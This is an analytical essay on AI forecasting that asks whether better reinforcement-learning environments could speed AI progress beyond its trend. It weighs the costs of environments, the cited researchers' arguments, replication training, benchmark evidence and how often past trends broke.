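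Ho had already accepted much of Millidge's case before this experiment. He found the point about synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another) the strongest. For example, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the original BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute by learning from BERT. Again, this helps a follower more than a leader. Ho was also unsure that data explains enough of the progress, because some studies try to exclude models trained this way and still find very fast progress. But he thought better data was the most likely reason that models improved in 2025 without much more training compute.

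### Why bought environments are different from better methods

Whether data belongs with methods depends on how a company gets it. A better filter for web pages is a modest amount of code that the company can use in every later run, whatever its size. Ten thousand tasks written by accountants and engineers take a large amount of human labour, and Redwood Research argues that data produced this way behaves more like compute. A company can keep accumulating it by spending money, but it isn't a multiplier on training compute.

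Suppose a company owns 100,000 tasks and buys another 50,000 every year. Its collection grows by 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third. To keep the collection growing by 50% a year, the company would have to spend 50% more every year at constant prices. These growth rates also overstate the useful growth, since the model masters the older tasks and stops learning from them. By contrast, a method that halves the compute needed for a given result still halves it when the training run is ten times as large, as long as the method works at that scale.

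Knowledge of how to make environments is an exception. If a company finds a way to write sound graders in half the time, it gets twice as many for its money. In his later post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt treated such discoveries as a multiplier on both environment spending and training compute, and thought they might account for most of the improvement in quality. But he expected them to carry over less well than other discoveries to models several years later.

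### What a billion dollars buys

In that post, Greenblatt also estimated how much companies could afford to spend on environments. He put OpenAI's 2025 budget at around $30 billion and Anthropic's at around $6 billion. He thought it reasonable for AI companies to spend a twentieth of such budgets on environments, which could easily come to $1 billion.

The table shows what $1 billion would buy at his prices and at the market prices that Barber and Denain collected. He calls the items environments, but at the lower prices they correspond to single tasks.

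| Price each | What the price corresponds to | Number for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | About an hour of a software engineer's time | 10 million |
| $200 | Lower end of the usual price of a task | 5 million |
| $2,000 | Upper end of the usual price of a task | 500,000 |
| $10,000 | Greenblatt's most expensive case | 100,000 |
| $20,000 | A copy of a website, or a rare, very complex coding task | 50,000 |
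| $300,000 | A high-quality copy of a product such as Slack | 3,300 |

Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. If each task cost $2,000, $1 billion would buy 500,000, about 20 times as many. Copies of websites are a small expense by comparison. OpenAI has bought hundreds, which at $20,000 each comes to several million dollars.

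Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. A company that insists on them gets a quarter or a fifth as many tasks for the same money. If it accepts shared licences, its competitors can train on the same tasks, which would raise the whole industry's level instead of giving one company a lead.

### The argument for expensive tasks

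Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, a post for Mechanize, that a company should buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each rather than five million at $200, because it also pays for the compute to train on each task.

They valued that compute at what customers would have paid for it. At the time, xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for its Grok 4 model. In Mechanize's experience, a rollout on a frontier task already produced about 100,000 tokens. Epoch AI had observed rollout length growing fivefold a year, so Erdil and colleagues expected 500,000 tokens per rollout a year later. They assumed 64 rollouts per task, as DeepSeek had used for its R1 model, and guessed that a company would use each task in five training runs, including research runs.

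500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 rollouts = $480 per run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 per task

With the 100,000 tokens of August 2025, the same calculation gives $480 over a task's lifetime. Erdil and colleagues concluded that companies should already be paying around $500 per task and would pay a few thousand dollars within about a year. Five months later, Barber and Denain found through interviews that prices were mostly $200 to $2,000, which is consistent with the $500 estimate but not yet as high as the predicted few thousand.

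Mechanize sells environments for software engineering, so it gains if companies come to believe that cheap tasks are a waste. The $15 price in the calculation is right only if a company could have sold the capacity to customers, because running a model costs the company less than it charges them. The fivefold growth in rollout length and the five reuses are also assumptions.

Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who does not sell environments, gives a much lower estimate. He puts the compute for a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's total of 320 rollouts is within his range, so they disagree about the cost per rollout, which Mechanize puts at $7.50. At Greenblatt's costs, 320 rollouts would cost $32 to $320.

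How much a company should pay for quality depends heavily on the cost of training on each task. Suppose it can buy a rough task for $100 or a careful one for $1,000. If training on either costs $2,400, the total rises from $2,500 to $3,400, so the careful task is worth buying if the model learns at least 36% more from it. If training costs $32, the total rises from $132 to $1,032, and the model would have to learn almost eight times as much from the careful task. Greenblatt's own rule of thumb was that spending on an environment can reasonably be within the same order of magnitude as the compute spent on it. Since rollouts are getting longer, both estimates suggest that buying more expensive tasks will make sense over time.

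### Why raising only one of them gives falling returns

Mechanize's calculation is based on the idea that data and compute are complements, meaning that each is more useful when there is more of the other.

Suppose a company doubles its RL compute but buys no new tasks. It can give the model twice as many attempts at each task, which helps at first. But the model soon solves many of the tasks every time, so it learns less and less from the extra compute.

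Buying more tasks without more compute has a different limit, because each task then gets less compute. If the company doubles the number of tasks and halves the rollouts for each from 64 to 32, the model learns less from hard tasks. For a task with a 2% pass rate, the share of groups with no successes rises from about a quarter to more than half. The company could keep groups of 64 and use each task in fewer runs, but then it would get less out of every task it paid for.

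Suppose the benefit of RL is proportional to √(compute × tasks), with tasks of equal quality. Quadrupling compute or the number of tasks alone would double the benefit, while quadrupling both would quadruple it. Getting that fourfold benefit from compute alone would take 16 times as much compute. The real relationship is surely messier, but any formula in which compute and tasks are complements has this general pattern.

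The benefit of more environments depends on which input is scarce. In May 2025, Greenblatt's understanding was that a shortage of useful environments was limiting RL, and that companies were quickly buying more. During such a shortage, another good environment helps a lot because it can use compute that is idle or badly used. Once the shortage ends, companies need more compute too, and further environments bring smaller gains. Ending a shortage would therefore tend to speed up progress only temporarily, unless the supplies of environments and compute both kept growing faster than before.

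### What companies spend now

Companies publish much more about their spending on compute than about their spending on environments. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. That is still the most specific figure available, but it describes a plan. Epoch AI put spending by OpenAI and Anthropic on all kinds of data "in the billions" in early 2026. Kourabi and Patel estimated that Surge AI, which sells environments, was taking in close to $1 billion a year, although this includes other work, such as supplying experts who grade a model's answers.

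Anthropic's filing to go public provides firmer numbers for compute. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports $8.9 billion of compute and infrastructure expenses in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which says compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. In April, Kim's *The great compute crunch* (2026) cited an expectation that the two companies together would spend nearly $65 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) gives about $50 billion for OpenAI alone, and adding Anthropic's spending from the first nine months would already bring the total above $65 billion.

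These sums include the cost of serving customers, so environments look like a smaller share of training spending than they are. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts Anthropic's spending on training models at $4.1 billion in 2025, and a $1 billion budget for environments would be about a quarter of that. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure.

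Compute can't keep growing at its current rate indefinitely. The computing power added each year by new AI chips grows only 2.5x a year, and the leading companies have grown faster by taking a larger share of the total, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains. For now, though, a company that wants to keep environments in proportion to compute has to increase its spending on them about as fast as its compute grows. If Anthropic's environment budget had stayed at $1 billion while its compute spending quadrupled, its environment spending per dollar of compute would have fallen by three quarters.

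Millidge thought it plausible that spending on data was growing 3x to 4x a year, about as fast as spending on compute, but he said he didn't have enough data to claim it. At that rate, environments would only keep pace with compute. Better environments would raise the growth of effective compute only if spending on them grew even faster, or if companies got much more useful training out of each dollar.

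## Why might better environments push progress above trend?

Greenblatt doesn't expect better environments to cause a jump, but he set out the argument for one in his Redwood Research post before replying to it. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. Companies scaled up RL compute quickly and couldn't find enough good tasks in time, so they used bad ones.
2. Bad tasks waste much of the compute that companies spend on them.
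3. Companies can get good tasks fairly soon.
4. The first large RL run on good tasks will therefore deliver the gain that earlier runs missed, and capability will jump.

### How well the argument holds up

There is some evidence that companies used bad tasks, but it is weaker than it looks. The researcher who told Barber and Denain about the many useless environments was talking about copies of websites. Early RL consisted mostly of maths and coding problems, which may have been much better. The leading companies also may not have trained on the poor environments on the market. They can turn them down, and one founder had noticed these companies doing substantially more of the work in-house.

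The claim that bad tasks waste compute has better support from the effects of impossible tasks and faulty graders described earlier. Erdil and colleagues add that a program can generate huge numbers of tasks cheaply, but these tasks vary less and their scores carry less information. They compare using such tasks in an expensive training run to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari.

However, the gain from ending waste is limited by how much the company was wasting. If half of its RL compute achieved nothing, good tasks would double the useful amount. A fourfold gain would require that three quarters achieved nothing. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute grows 16-fold in a normal year. For ending waste to produce a gain that large, about 94% of the RL compute must have achieved nothing, and even then the gain would apply only to the RL part of training.

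The argument is stronger if good tasks also teach skills that bad ones can't teach with any amount of compute. In a likely example from the Corecraft experiment, GPT-5.2 treated a search capped at ten results as a complete list. A model trained only in mock shops where every search returns all the results has no reason to check for missing ones, however long it trains.

The weakest claim is that good tasks will arrive soon. Companies do have the money, and Barber and Denain report that the big data suppliers can staff a project faster than a customer could hire. But money doesn't remove the shortage of people who can check tasks. In the comments under his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt said he expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute. He argued that they already have an industrial process for buying more compute, while spending on environments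 is hard to increase quickly without waste.

How quickly the gain arrives matters as much as its size. Suppose good tasks add six months of progress beyond the trend. If companies get all of it within six months, they make a year's progress in half a year, doubling the pace. If the gain is spread over three years, they make three and a half years' progress in three, which is about 17% faster and would be hard to see in noisy data.

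### Has serious work on environments only just begun?

One defense of the argument is that companies started late. If they paid little attention to environments until 2025, then better environments can't have driven much of the earlier progress, and most of the benefit is still to come.

Vladimir Nesov, commenting under Greenblatt's Redwood Research post, estimated the delay from how long OpenAI's competitors took to match its chatbots before the current wave of RL. Anthropic took about a year and a half, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google had not matched them after more than two years, and its first frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, already relied on RL. Nesov concluded that companies would need about two years to do RL on checkable tasks well, which points to 2026 or 2027.

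Nesov's estimate is a reasonable guess, but it is based on one company that caught up and one that didn't. It also measures how long followers need to reach a leader, whereas the trend tracks the best model available at any time. The estimate therefore supports a jump above trend only if the leader was also doing RL badly. If OpenAI was already doing RL well in 2025, its competitors could spend the next two years catching up without moving the frontier.

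Greenblatt replies that companies must take the effort they spend on environments from other work. Suppose a company moves fifty engineers from cleaning pretraining text to building environments. If the old work would have improved the model by four points and the new work improves it by five, the company gains only one point from the move. He thinks companies are always shifting people this way, and that the trend already reflects these shifts.

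He accepted that progress would run above trend if building environments were a much better use of those engineers' time and if companies had hardly begun to benefit from it. But he called this "a pretty specific hypothesis" and saw little public evidence for it.

Some of the evidence since then is consistent with gains that start late. The $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed spending was for the year from September 2025, so models trained on whatever it bought would mostly have come out in 2026 or later. But a larger budget doesn't show that the earlier environments were too poor to help. Epoch AI describes the rise in the best ECI score since September 2024 as linear, so a delayed gain has not yet made the score rise faster, though much of the period Nesov named is still to come.

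### Botched training runs

Some people have the same hope for training runs in general. Perhaps companies have been making serious mistakes in their largest runs, and progress will speed up once they stop making them.

Greenblatt agrees about the mistakes. In his Redwood Research post, he writes that a company gets only one or a few attempts at its largest scale, often on a new cluster of chips that doesn't yet work properly, while it is hiring fast and rushing to release models. By the time its engineers have learned to train well at one scale, the company has moved on to a larger one, where new things go wrong. He therefore expects companies always to lose some efficiency this way, so fixing old mistakes doesn't put a company ahead if its next run has new ones.

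Greenblatt also argues that the loss can't be enormous. Suppose a company spends 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a run but makes so many mistakes that the result is no better than that of a well-executed run with 10²⁶ FLOP. It could have got the same model by training at a quarter of the scale, where it knew how to avoid those mistakes. If the loss were much greater than fourfold, the smaller run would have been the better choice. He estimates that a fourfold gain is worth about half a year of progress, so even fixing every mistake would bring only a modest lead.

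The fourfold limit assumes that engineers notice the trouble in time to fall back on the smaller run. It also doesn't cover poor environments. A smaller run can avoid problems of scale, such as a faulty chip cluster, but a grader with a loophole is just as faulty in a run a quarter of the size. Poor environments could therefore cause a more than fourfold loss that no company could easily have avoided.

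Greenblatt expects the unfixed mistakes to matter most when compute stops growing. Engineers would then have time to get training right at a fixed scale, and their fixes would soften a slowdown by keeping progress going for a while.

### A "GPT-3 moment" for RL

In June 2025, Mechanize offered a more ambitious reason to expect a jump. Before OpenAI's GPT-3, developers usually pretrained a model on general text and then trained it further on the task they cared about. Because of its scale, GPT-3 could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and it often beat models with specialised training.

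Mechanize thinks RL is still at an early stage. Companies train on a fairly small number of environments, and the resulting skills break down outside them. It expects training on thousands of varied environments to produce a model that adapts quickly to new tasks. If this happened fairly suddenly, a forecast based on the gains from small collections of environments would miss it.

Mechanize estimates that RL on the scale of the largest pretraining runs would need on the order of 10,000 years of tasks, measured by how long a person would take to do them. Its starting point is DeepSeek's R1 model, which trained on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, a person working without a break would need about six years to do them all. R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Mechanize calculates that the larger run would use about a thousand times as much. That run would need about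 6,000 years of tasks if the model attempted each one as often as R1 did, though Mechanize admits that it has little data on how often future runs will repeat each task. By its estimate, making the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* took about 10,000 years of human work too.

Ten thousand years of nonstop work is 87.6 million hours, or about 11 million eight-hour tasks. At market prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, they would cost between $2.2 billion and $22 billion, and somebody would also have to check them all. Mechanize therefore proposed existing software as a cheaper source of tasks.

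#### Replication training

In what Mechanize calls replication training, the model rebuilds an existing program. For example, it might be given a detailed specification of a command-line tool that encrypts files and have to write its own version. The grader then checks whether this version behaves exactly like the original. The original program produces the right answers, so nobody has to work them out by hand, and the internet has a great deal of software to copy.

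Mechanize chose this kind of task because it requires things that models were bad at in 2025. The model has to follow long instructions exactly, notice its own mistakes and keep working carefully on something that might take a person months.

Epoch AI and METR have since built such a benchmark, MirrorCode. According to Epoch AI, it contains 25 programs, including data tools, cryptography software and interpreters for programming languages. The model has to write a program that produces exactly the same output as the original, even on hidden tests, without ever seeing the original code.

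The results show that models have improved at such tasks. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The developers believe an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 scored 56% overall, the highest at the time, although every model failed the most complex tasks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the developers estimated the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

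MirrorCode shows that developers can build and automatically grade replication tasks that would take a person weeks. But it is a test, so its scores don't show whether practice on similar tasks produced the improvement, or whether learning to copy programs makes a model better at other work. Because the programs are open source, a model may also have seen the code during pretraining. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to have memorised.

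MirrorCode also indicates roughly what training on such long tasks would cost. A group of 64 attempts at gotree, at $251 each, would cost about $16,000. A single run of one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600, so 64 attempts would cost about $166,000. Companies pay less for their own compute, perhaps a third of these prices according to Greenblatt's comments. Even so, with plenty of free software to copy, compute would be the constraint.

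#### Would the skills carry over?

Mechanize itself sees limits to replication training. It concedes that engineers rarely need to copy a program exactly and that thorough tests still take a lot of work to write. It expects that a model trained this way could complete a complex project from a precise design but would lack broader abilities, such as managing other people's work or planning outside software.

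The experiments on variety partly support Mechanize's view, but in the Agent-World project the benefit levelled off after a few hundred environments. A GPT-3 moment would require gains to grow as the collection reaches the thousands. The models in these experiments were small, so larger ones might behave differently. A founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks, which are among the easiest to produce in bulk, transfer less well than others.

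In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel saw the environment industry as a reason for pessimism. Companies were paying for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this practice would be pointless if models were close to learning on the job as people do, since people don't need to rehearse every program they may one day use. Mechanize could answer that models need separate practice for each skill because RL hasn't had its GPT-3 moment, so what companies were buying in 2025 fits both views.

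RL also gives a model far less information per token than the pretraining that produced GPT-3. In pretraining, the model learns from every token of text, but in RL on checkable tasks it may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets any feedback, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out. A pass-or-fail grade contains at most one bit of information, and only about 0.14 bits on average for a task with a 2% pass rate. RL can still teach things that text doesn't contain. But a thousand times more RL compute yields far less information than a thousand times more pretraining did, so GPT-3's success is a poor guide to what the same growth would achieve in RL.

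Greenblatt's reading of history does little to support Mechanize's argument either. He counts perhaps two massive breaks in the trend of AI progress over the past twenty years or so. He dates the first to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, and tentatively dates the second to the scaling up of pretraining that began with GPT-1. If he is right, GPT-3 was a striking result of a change that had started two models earlier.

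### Better grading, and the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students in which the answers are proofs. A program can easily check a numerical answer, but a proof written in ordinary language has to be read and judged. Some people concluded that OpenAI had found a much better way to grade proofs.

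Many tasks outside mathematics lack a clean test. Even in programming, tests don't measure whether a design is good. A grader that could reliably judge qualities like this would make much more ordinary work usable for RL.

OpenAI encouraged these hopes. Its announcement, which a reader quoted in a comment on a Redwood Research post, described the model as a general language model rather than a system built for formal mathematics. OpenAI planned to use the new techniques in later models but didn't intend to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for many months, which made a jump in late 2025 or early 2026 seem possible. Nesov took the result as a sign that models could already do far more on informally graded tasks in principle than anyone was getting from them in practice.

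Greenblatt thought the advance was probably real but guessed it was worth less than three months of progress in software work. Coding tasks usually come with tests, so a better judge of proofs would add little there, except on softer qualities such as readability. He also noted that OpenAI had strong reasons to talk up the result. Google DeepMind did about as well at the same Olympiad, probably without the same technique, which suggests the whole field was already close to the same result.

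The results of 2026 mostly support him. In September, Epoch AI published separate ECI scores for mathematics and software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. If a breakthrough in grading proofs had carried over fully to software, the company that made it would probably lead in both.

But the gap in software is small, equal to about two and a half months of progress if the software score rises as fast as the overall index. For comparison, Epoch AI gives several leading models of 2024 and 2025 uncertainty ranges roughly three to five points wide on the overall ECI. Other tests rank the models differently. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that Astra leads on Terminal-Bench v4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and OpenAI calls Astra the best model for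 software engineering to date. Anthropic may have had better coding environments, or may have found its own way of grading informal work. Nobody outside the companies can tell these explanations apart using only the scores.

Work that has no clean check is a better test of the hopes about grading. In Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase evaluation, models work on simulated office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means winning about 63% of comparisons. Astra's analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse. This is progress on work that is hard to grade, but the result gives no evidence that it came from the technique behind the Olympiad model.

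### More kinds of work, and more revenue

A more modest version of the argument is that better environments could make models useful in many more jobs, even if they don't make them more capable in general. AI companies' revenue could then grow faster than before.

Until 2025, companies concentrated their RL on coding, mathematics, web research and general use of software tools. Much paid office work happens in programs such as Excel, Salesforce and Photoshop, and engineers have to build a way for a model to operate each program before the model can practise in it. Barber and Denain found that this engineering work was growing quickly. One founder thought that environments for office work were "going to explode this year", because AI companies look for tasks that are both valuable and easy to measure. Some are also working with software makers. Anthropic has partnered with Benchling, which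 makes software for biologists, and OpenAI with Shopify and Stripe.

A modest improvement in accuracy at each step of a task can make customers much more willing to pay for a model's work. Suppose an expense report takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It gets the whole report right only 35% of the time, so somebody has to check everything. If practice in a good copy of the accounting software raises accuracy on each step to 97%, the model gets 74% of reports right. A customer might start paying somewhere between 35% and 74%. A broad index of capability would hardly move, because few of its benchmarks involve expense reports.

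This version avoids most of the doubts about transfer, because it assumes only that practice helps with the tasks the model has practised. But a company has to build the environments one program at a time, so the revenue could easily arrive gradually. In 2025, for example, models could already use spreadsheets, though badly, and they improved over several months. Companies have also been adding new kinds of environment all along, so past revenue growth should already include some of the effect.

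Better environments can't remove other obstacles, such as companies blocking AI agents from their sites. Amazon has blocked most agents from its site and sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a shopping agent.

It would also be hard to tell whether revenue had broken its trend, because revenue has a shorter and less regular history than capability. Revenue depends on prices and on how quickly customers change their habits, as well as on what models can do. Higher revenue could still affect capability indirectly, since companies could spend it on more compute and environments. In that case, their budgets would grow before their models started improving faster.

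## Why might the improvement already be in the trend?

Greenblatt's replies to particular stories about a jump draw on one general argument, which would apply to almost any promising advance.

### The argument and the evidence for it

The argument in his Redwood Research post runs roughly as follows.

1. Better environments produced a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025.
2. A long-running trend is the sum of many advances, and many of them look big enough to speed up progress to the people working on them.
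3. When a company puts more effort into environments, it takes that effort from other work that was almost as useful.
4. Further improvement in environments therefore keeps progress on its trend. Without it, or something equally good, progress would slow.

Greenblatt expects the first premise to be true, but he gives no figure for it. Companies don't publish how much their environments contributed, so the public evidence is indirect. In May 2025, also writing for Redwood Research, he guessed that OpenAI's o3 improved on o1 mostly through more, and possibly better, RL, and that OpenAI probably had to build many additional environments to train it.

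Benchmark results also hint that the improvement may already be in the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of them: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a set-up that recent RL training hasn't focused on.

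We would expect this pattern if practice on checkable tasks caused the acceleration. But models also began to reason at length before answering at around the same time. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before then, so it could have missed a change. We also can't use the pattern to separate the effect of better environments from the effects of more environments or more compute.

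### Why each advance looks decisive

The second premise explains how progress can be steady when individual advances are not. Suppose the size of each advance is so unpredictable that its standard deviation equals its average. If a year's progress comes from four independent advances, the total typically varies by about 50% from year to year, compared with about 10% if it comes from 100. This is because the relative spread shrinks with the square root of the number of advances. The averaging fails when one advance is larger than all the others combined.

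Greenblatt pointed out in May 2025 that the time horizon had grown surprisingly smoothly even though the sources of progress had probably shifted. He compared AI to other industries, where the effects of new approaches also tend to average out into a smooth trend.

An advance can look like an acceleration to the people who make it even if it only keeps progress on trend. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days. At that pace, a two-hour horizon would grow to nearly three hours in three months. An engineer whose new environments achieved this on their own would have good reason to think that progress was about to speed up, even though staying on trend takes four advances of that size every year.

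Greenblatt says he made a similar mistake. At the start of 2025, he thought a large increase in RL, along with bigger training runs that worked well, might plausibly push the time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a time horizon of 138 minutes, according to the original estimate listed in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). He later wrote that he had been too optimistic even given what he knew at the time.

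If AI has always needed further advances to stay on its trend, there should always be some promising idea around, so the existence of one is weak evidence of a jump. A lack of promising ideas would be what Greenblatt calls a "bear signal", a reason to expect a slowdown. Suppose progress jumps above its trend in one year out of ten, and people can name an exciting idea in every such year but also in 95% of ordinary years. Learning that they have one this year raises the chance of a jump from 10% to only about 10.5%. A measured result, such as a large gain on a frontier model, would be much stronger evidence than excitement.

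### What if environments contribute twice as much?

To illustrate displacement with invented numbers, suppose a normal year brings 100 units of progress, 30 of them from better environments. Now suppose the environments' contribution doubles to 60.

| | Environments | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Environments double, other work unchanged | 60 | 70 | 130 |
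| Environments double, other work loses 20 | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Environments double, other work loses 30 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Environments unchanged, other work loses 30 | 30 | 40 | 70 |

If the company improves its environments without taking anything from other work, total progress rises by 30%. If it takes staff and compute from other work, and that work then yields 20 units less, total progress rises by only 10%. The ECI has risen by 14 points a year, so a 10% faster pace would add 1.4 points after a year, which is less than the uncertainty in a typical model's score. The contribution also has to stay at 60 in later years, or the extra progress is a one-time gain.

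Other work can also yield less for reasons unrelated to environments. In August 2025, Greenblatt noted that returns from pretraining seemed weaker than before. If weaker returns cut the rest of the company's progress from 70 units to 40, doubling the contribution of environments from 30 units to 60 would keep the total at 100. Without the doubling, the total would fall to 70, so better environments would be very valuable even though progress stayed on trend.

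How much other work a company gives up to build environments depends on which resources it uses. Engineers who move to building environments stop doing their old work, but much of the labour comes from outside suppliers. These suppliers hire accountants, programmers and other specialists, most of whom wouldn't otherwise work on AI training. The company pays for them with money it could have spent on compute, and some of its own staff's time goes to checking the tasks. Greenblatt's third premise is therefore more convincing for a company's researchers than for its whole budget, and nobody has published an estimate of how much other work is lost.

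### How often does AI progress break its trend?

Greenblatt counts perhaps two massive breaks in the past twenty years or so, which suggests about one per decade. In a footnote to his Redwood Research post, he says he would also be sympathetic to one every twenty years or one every seven. If breaks arrive at random, the chance of at least one within two years is 18% at his main rate, 10% at the lower rate and 25% at the higher. The possibility of such a break is part of why he doesn't give a very low probability to the full automation of AI research within a few years. But a break could come from many sources, so the chance that better environments cause one is smaller.

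Two cases allow only a rough estimate of a rate. If we observe two random events in twenty years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one every 83 years to one every three years. The chance of a break within two years could therefore be from 2% to about 50%.

Greenblatt also chose the cases with hindsight. AlexNet counts as a break because of what followed it, and someone making the list in 2013 couldn't have been sure it belonged. He puts a question mark next to the second case, the scaling up of pretraining, and without it his count would fall by half.

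The count also leaves out reasoning models. Greenblatt thought that these models and the growth of RL had probably made progress in 2025 somewhat faster than the trend, but had not caused a massive break. When Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, the best fit across the three accelerating measures was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. If any lasting change of rate counts as a trend break, this is the third in twenty years, or roughly one every seven years.

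This third case is the most relevant to environments, since RL on checkable tasks was part of the change. But it came with a new way of training and using models, whereas better environments would mean doing the same kind of training with better material. A commenter on the Redwood Research post observed that Greenblatt's two breaks both depended on hardware. AlexNet ran on graphics chips, and large-scale pretraining needed thousands of such chips linked together. If massive breaks usually need new hardware or far more of it, better environments are unlikely to cause one, although this pattern comes from only two cases and was noticed after the fact.

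### Where a steady line could come from

Averaging can explain why a trend is smooth, but not why progress continues at a particular speed. The speed may depend on how companies decide what to train on. A company looks for valuable work that its model does badly, builds or buys data and environments that teach the missing skills, and includes them in the next training run. Customers then try the new model on harder work, and the company finds the next gaps.

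This process could explain why environments always seem poor. Companies have usually only just begun to build environments for the skills that models lack, so the newest environments may be crude even while older ones improve. Dwarkesh Patel wrote in the introduction to his podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* that he thinks data from human experts underlies most of today's AI progress.

#### The data theory of time horizons

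A reader commenting on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggested how training data might be connected to METR's time horizon. To get through each part of a task, a model needs relevant evidence about what to do, some from its training data and some from what it finds out while working. If the amount of relevant training data grows exponentially, the time horizon might too.

A simple version of this idea treats a long task as a series of steps. Suppose a model fails at each step with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is

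(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 50% time horizon is the length at which this chance falls to one half, which is approximately

*n* ≈ 0.69 ÷ *p*

A model that fails 2% of steps has a horizon of about 34 steps. If each step takes a person five minutes, those steps add up to just under three hours. Cutting the failure rate to 1% raises the horizon to 69 steps, or nearly six hours. Under these assumptions, halving the failure rate doubles the horizon, however long the horizon already is.

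Suppose a company has to quadruple the relevant data to halve the failure rate. If relevant data grows by the same factor every year, the horizon doubles at regular intervals, as METR's trend line assumes. To double the horizon every 170 days, the company would need about 20 times as much relevant data each year as the year before. If doubling the data were enough to halve the failure rate, it would need only 4.4 times as much.

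This theory would explain why Greenblatt's argument might be right. Companies would constantly need new environments to keep relevant data growing at its usual rate, and progress would go above trend only if the data grew faster than that. The theory could also explain why progress in software sped up, because companies have devoted a larger share of their data to software engineering. And it fits the experiments described earlier, in which models improved most on tests that resembled their training.

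However, nobody has measured "relevant data", and the commenter called the theory "annoying retrodiction", meaning that it explains a result already known. The simple version also doesn't account for models noticing and fixing their mistakes, or for longer reasoning, which can raise a model's success rate without new training data.

### Is the line too short and noisy to extend?

Another commenter on the Redwood Research post agreed with Greenblatt's conclusion but thought he relied too much on METR's trend. Without GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose results are very noisy, the trend covered only about two years. Well-known trends such as Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, have lasted far longer. The commenter also doubted that time horizon measures what people care about.

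Later revisions support the complaint about noise. For its January 2026 update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed others. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the AI systems themselves had not changed. The estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, and the confidence interval for the new doubling time was 107 to 161 days. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated how long the others would take.

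A doubling time of 131 days instead of 165 means about 26% more doublings per year. In the invented example, doubling the contribution of environments has close to the same effect, even if nothing is displaced. A real acceleration of that size could therefore be hard to distinguish from a change in the test.

Noise makes every forecast less certain, including a forecast of slower progress, but it doesn't make a jump more likely. This commenter thought a slowdown by 2027 was more likely than a speed-up. Greenblatt's argument also holds if the slope is poorly estimated, because it depends on what produced past progress, not on exactly how fast that progress was.

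### Does a trend need an explanation?

Some people think forecasters shouldn't extend a trend without saying what causes it. If pretraining drove most of the progress until 2024 and RL has driven much of it since, then anyone who expects the trend to continue is partly hoping that somebody will find another source of progress when RL weakens. More money and more researchers make this more likely, but nobody knows how to calculate how much of either the next useful idea will require, or when it will come.

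In 2024, reports that larger pretraining runs were giving disappointing returns appeared around the time that reasoning models arrived. Companies may always have several methods in reserve and turn to the next one when the current one weakens. Or they may have been lucky, and progress would have slowed if reasoning models had arrived two years later. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single change of method.

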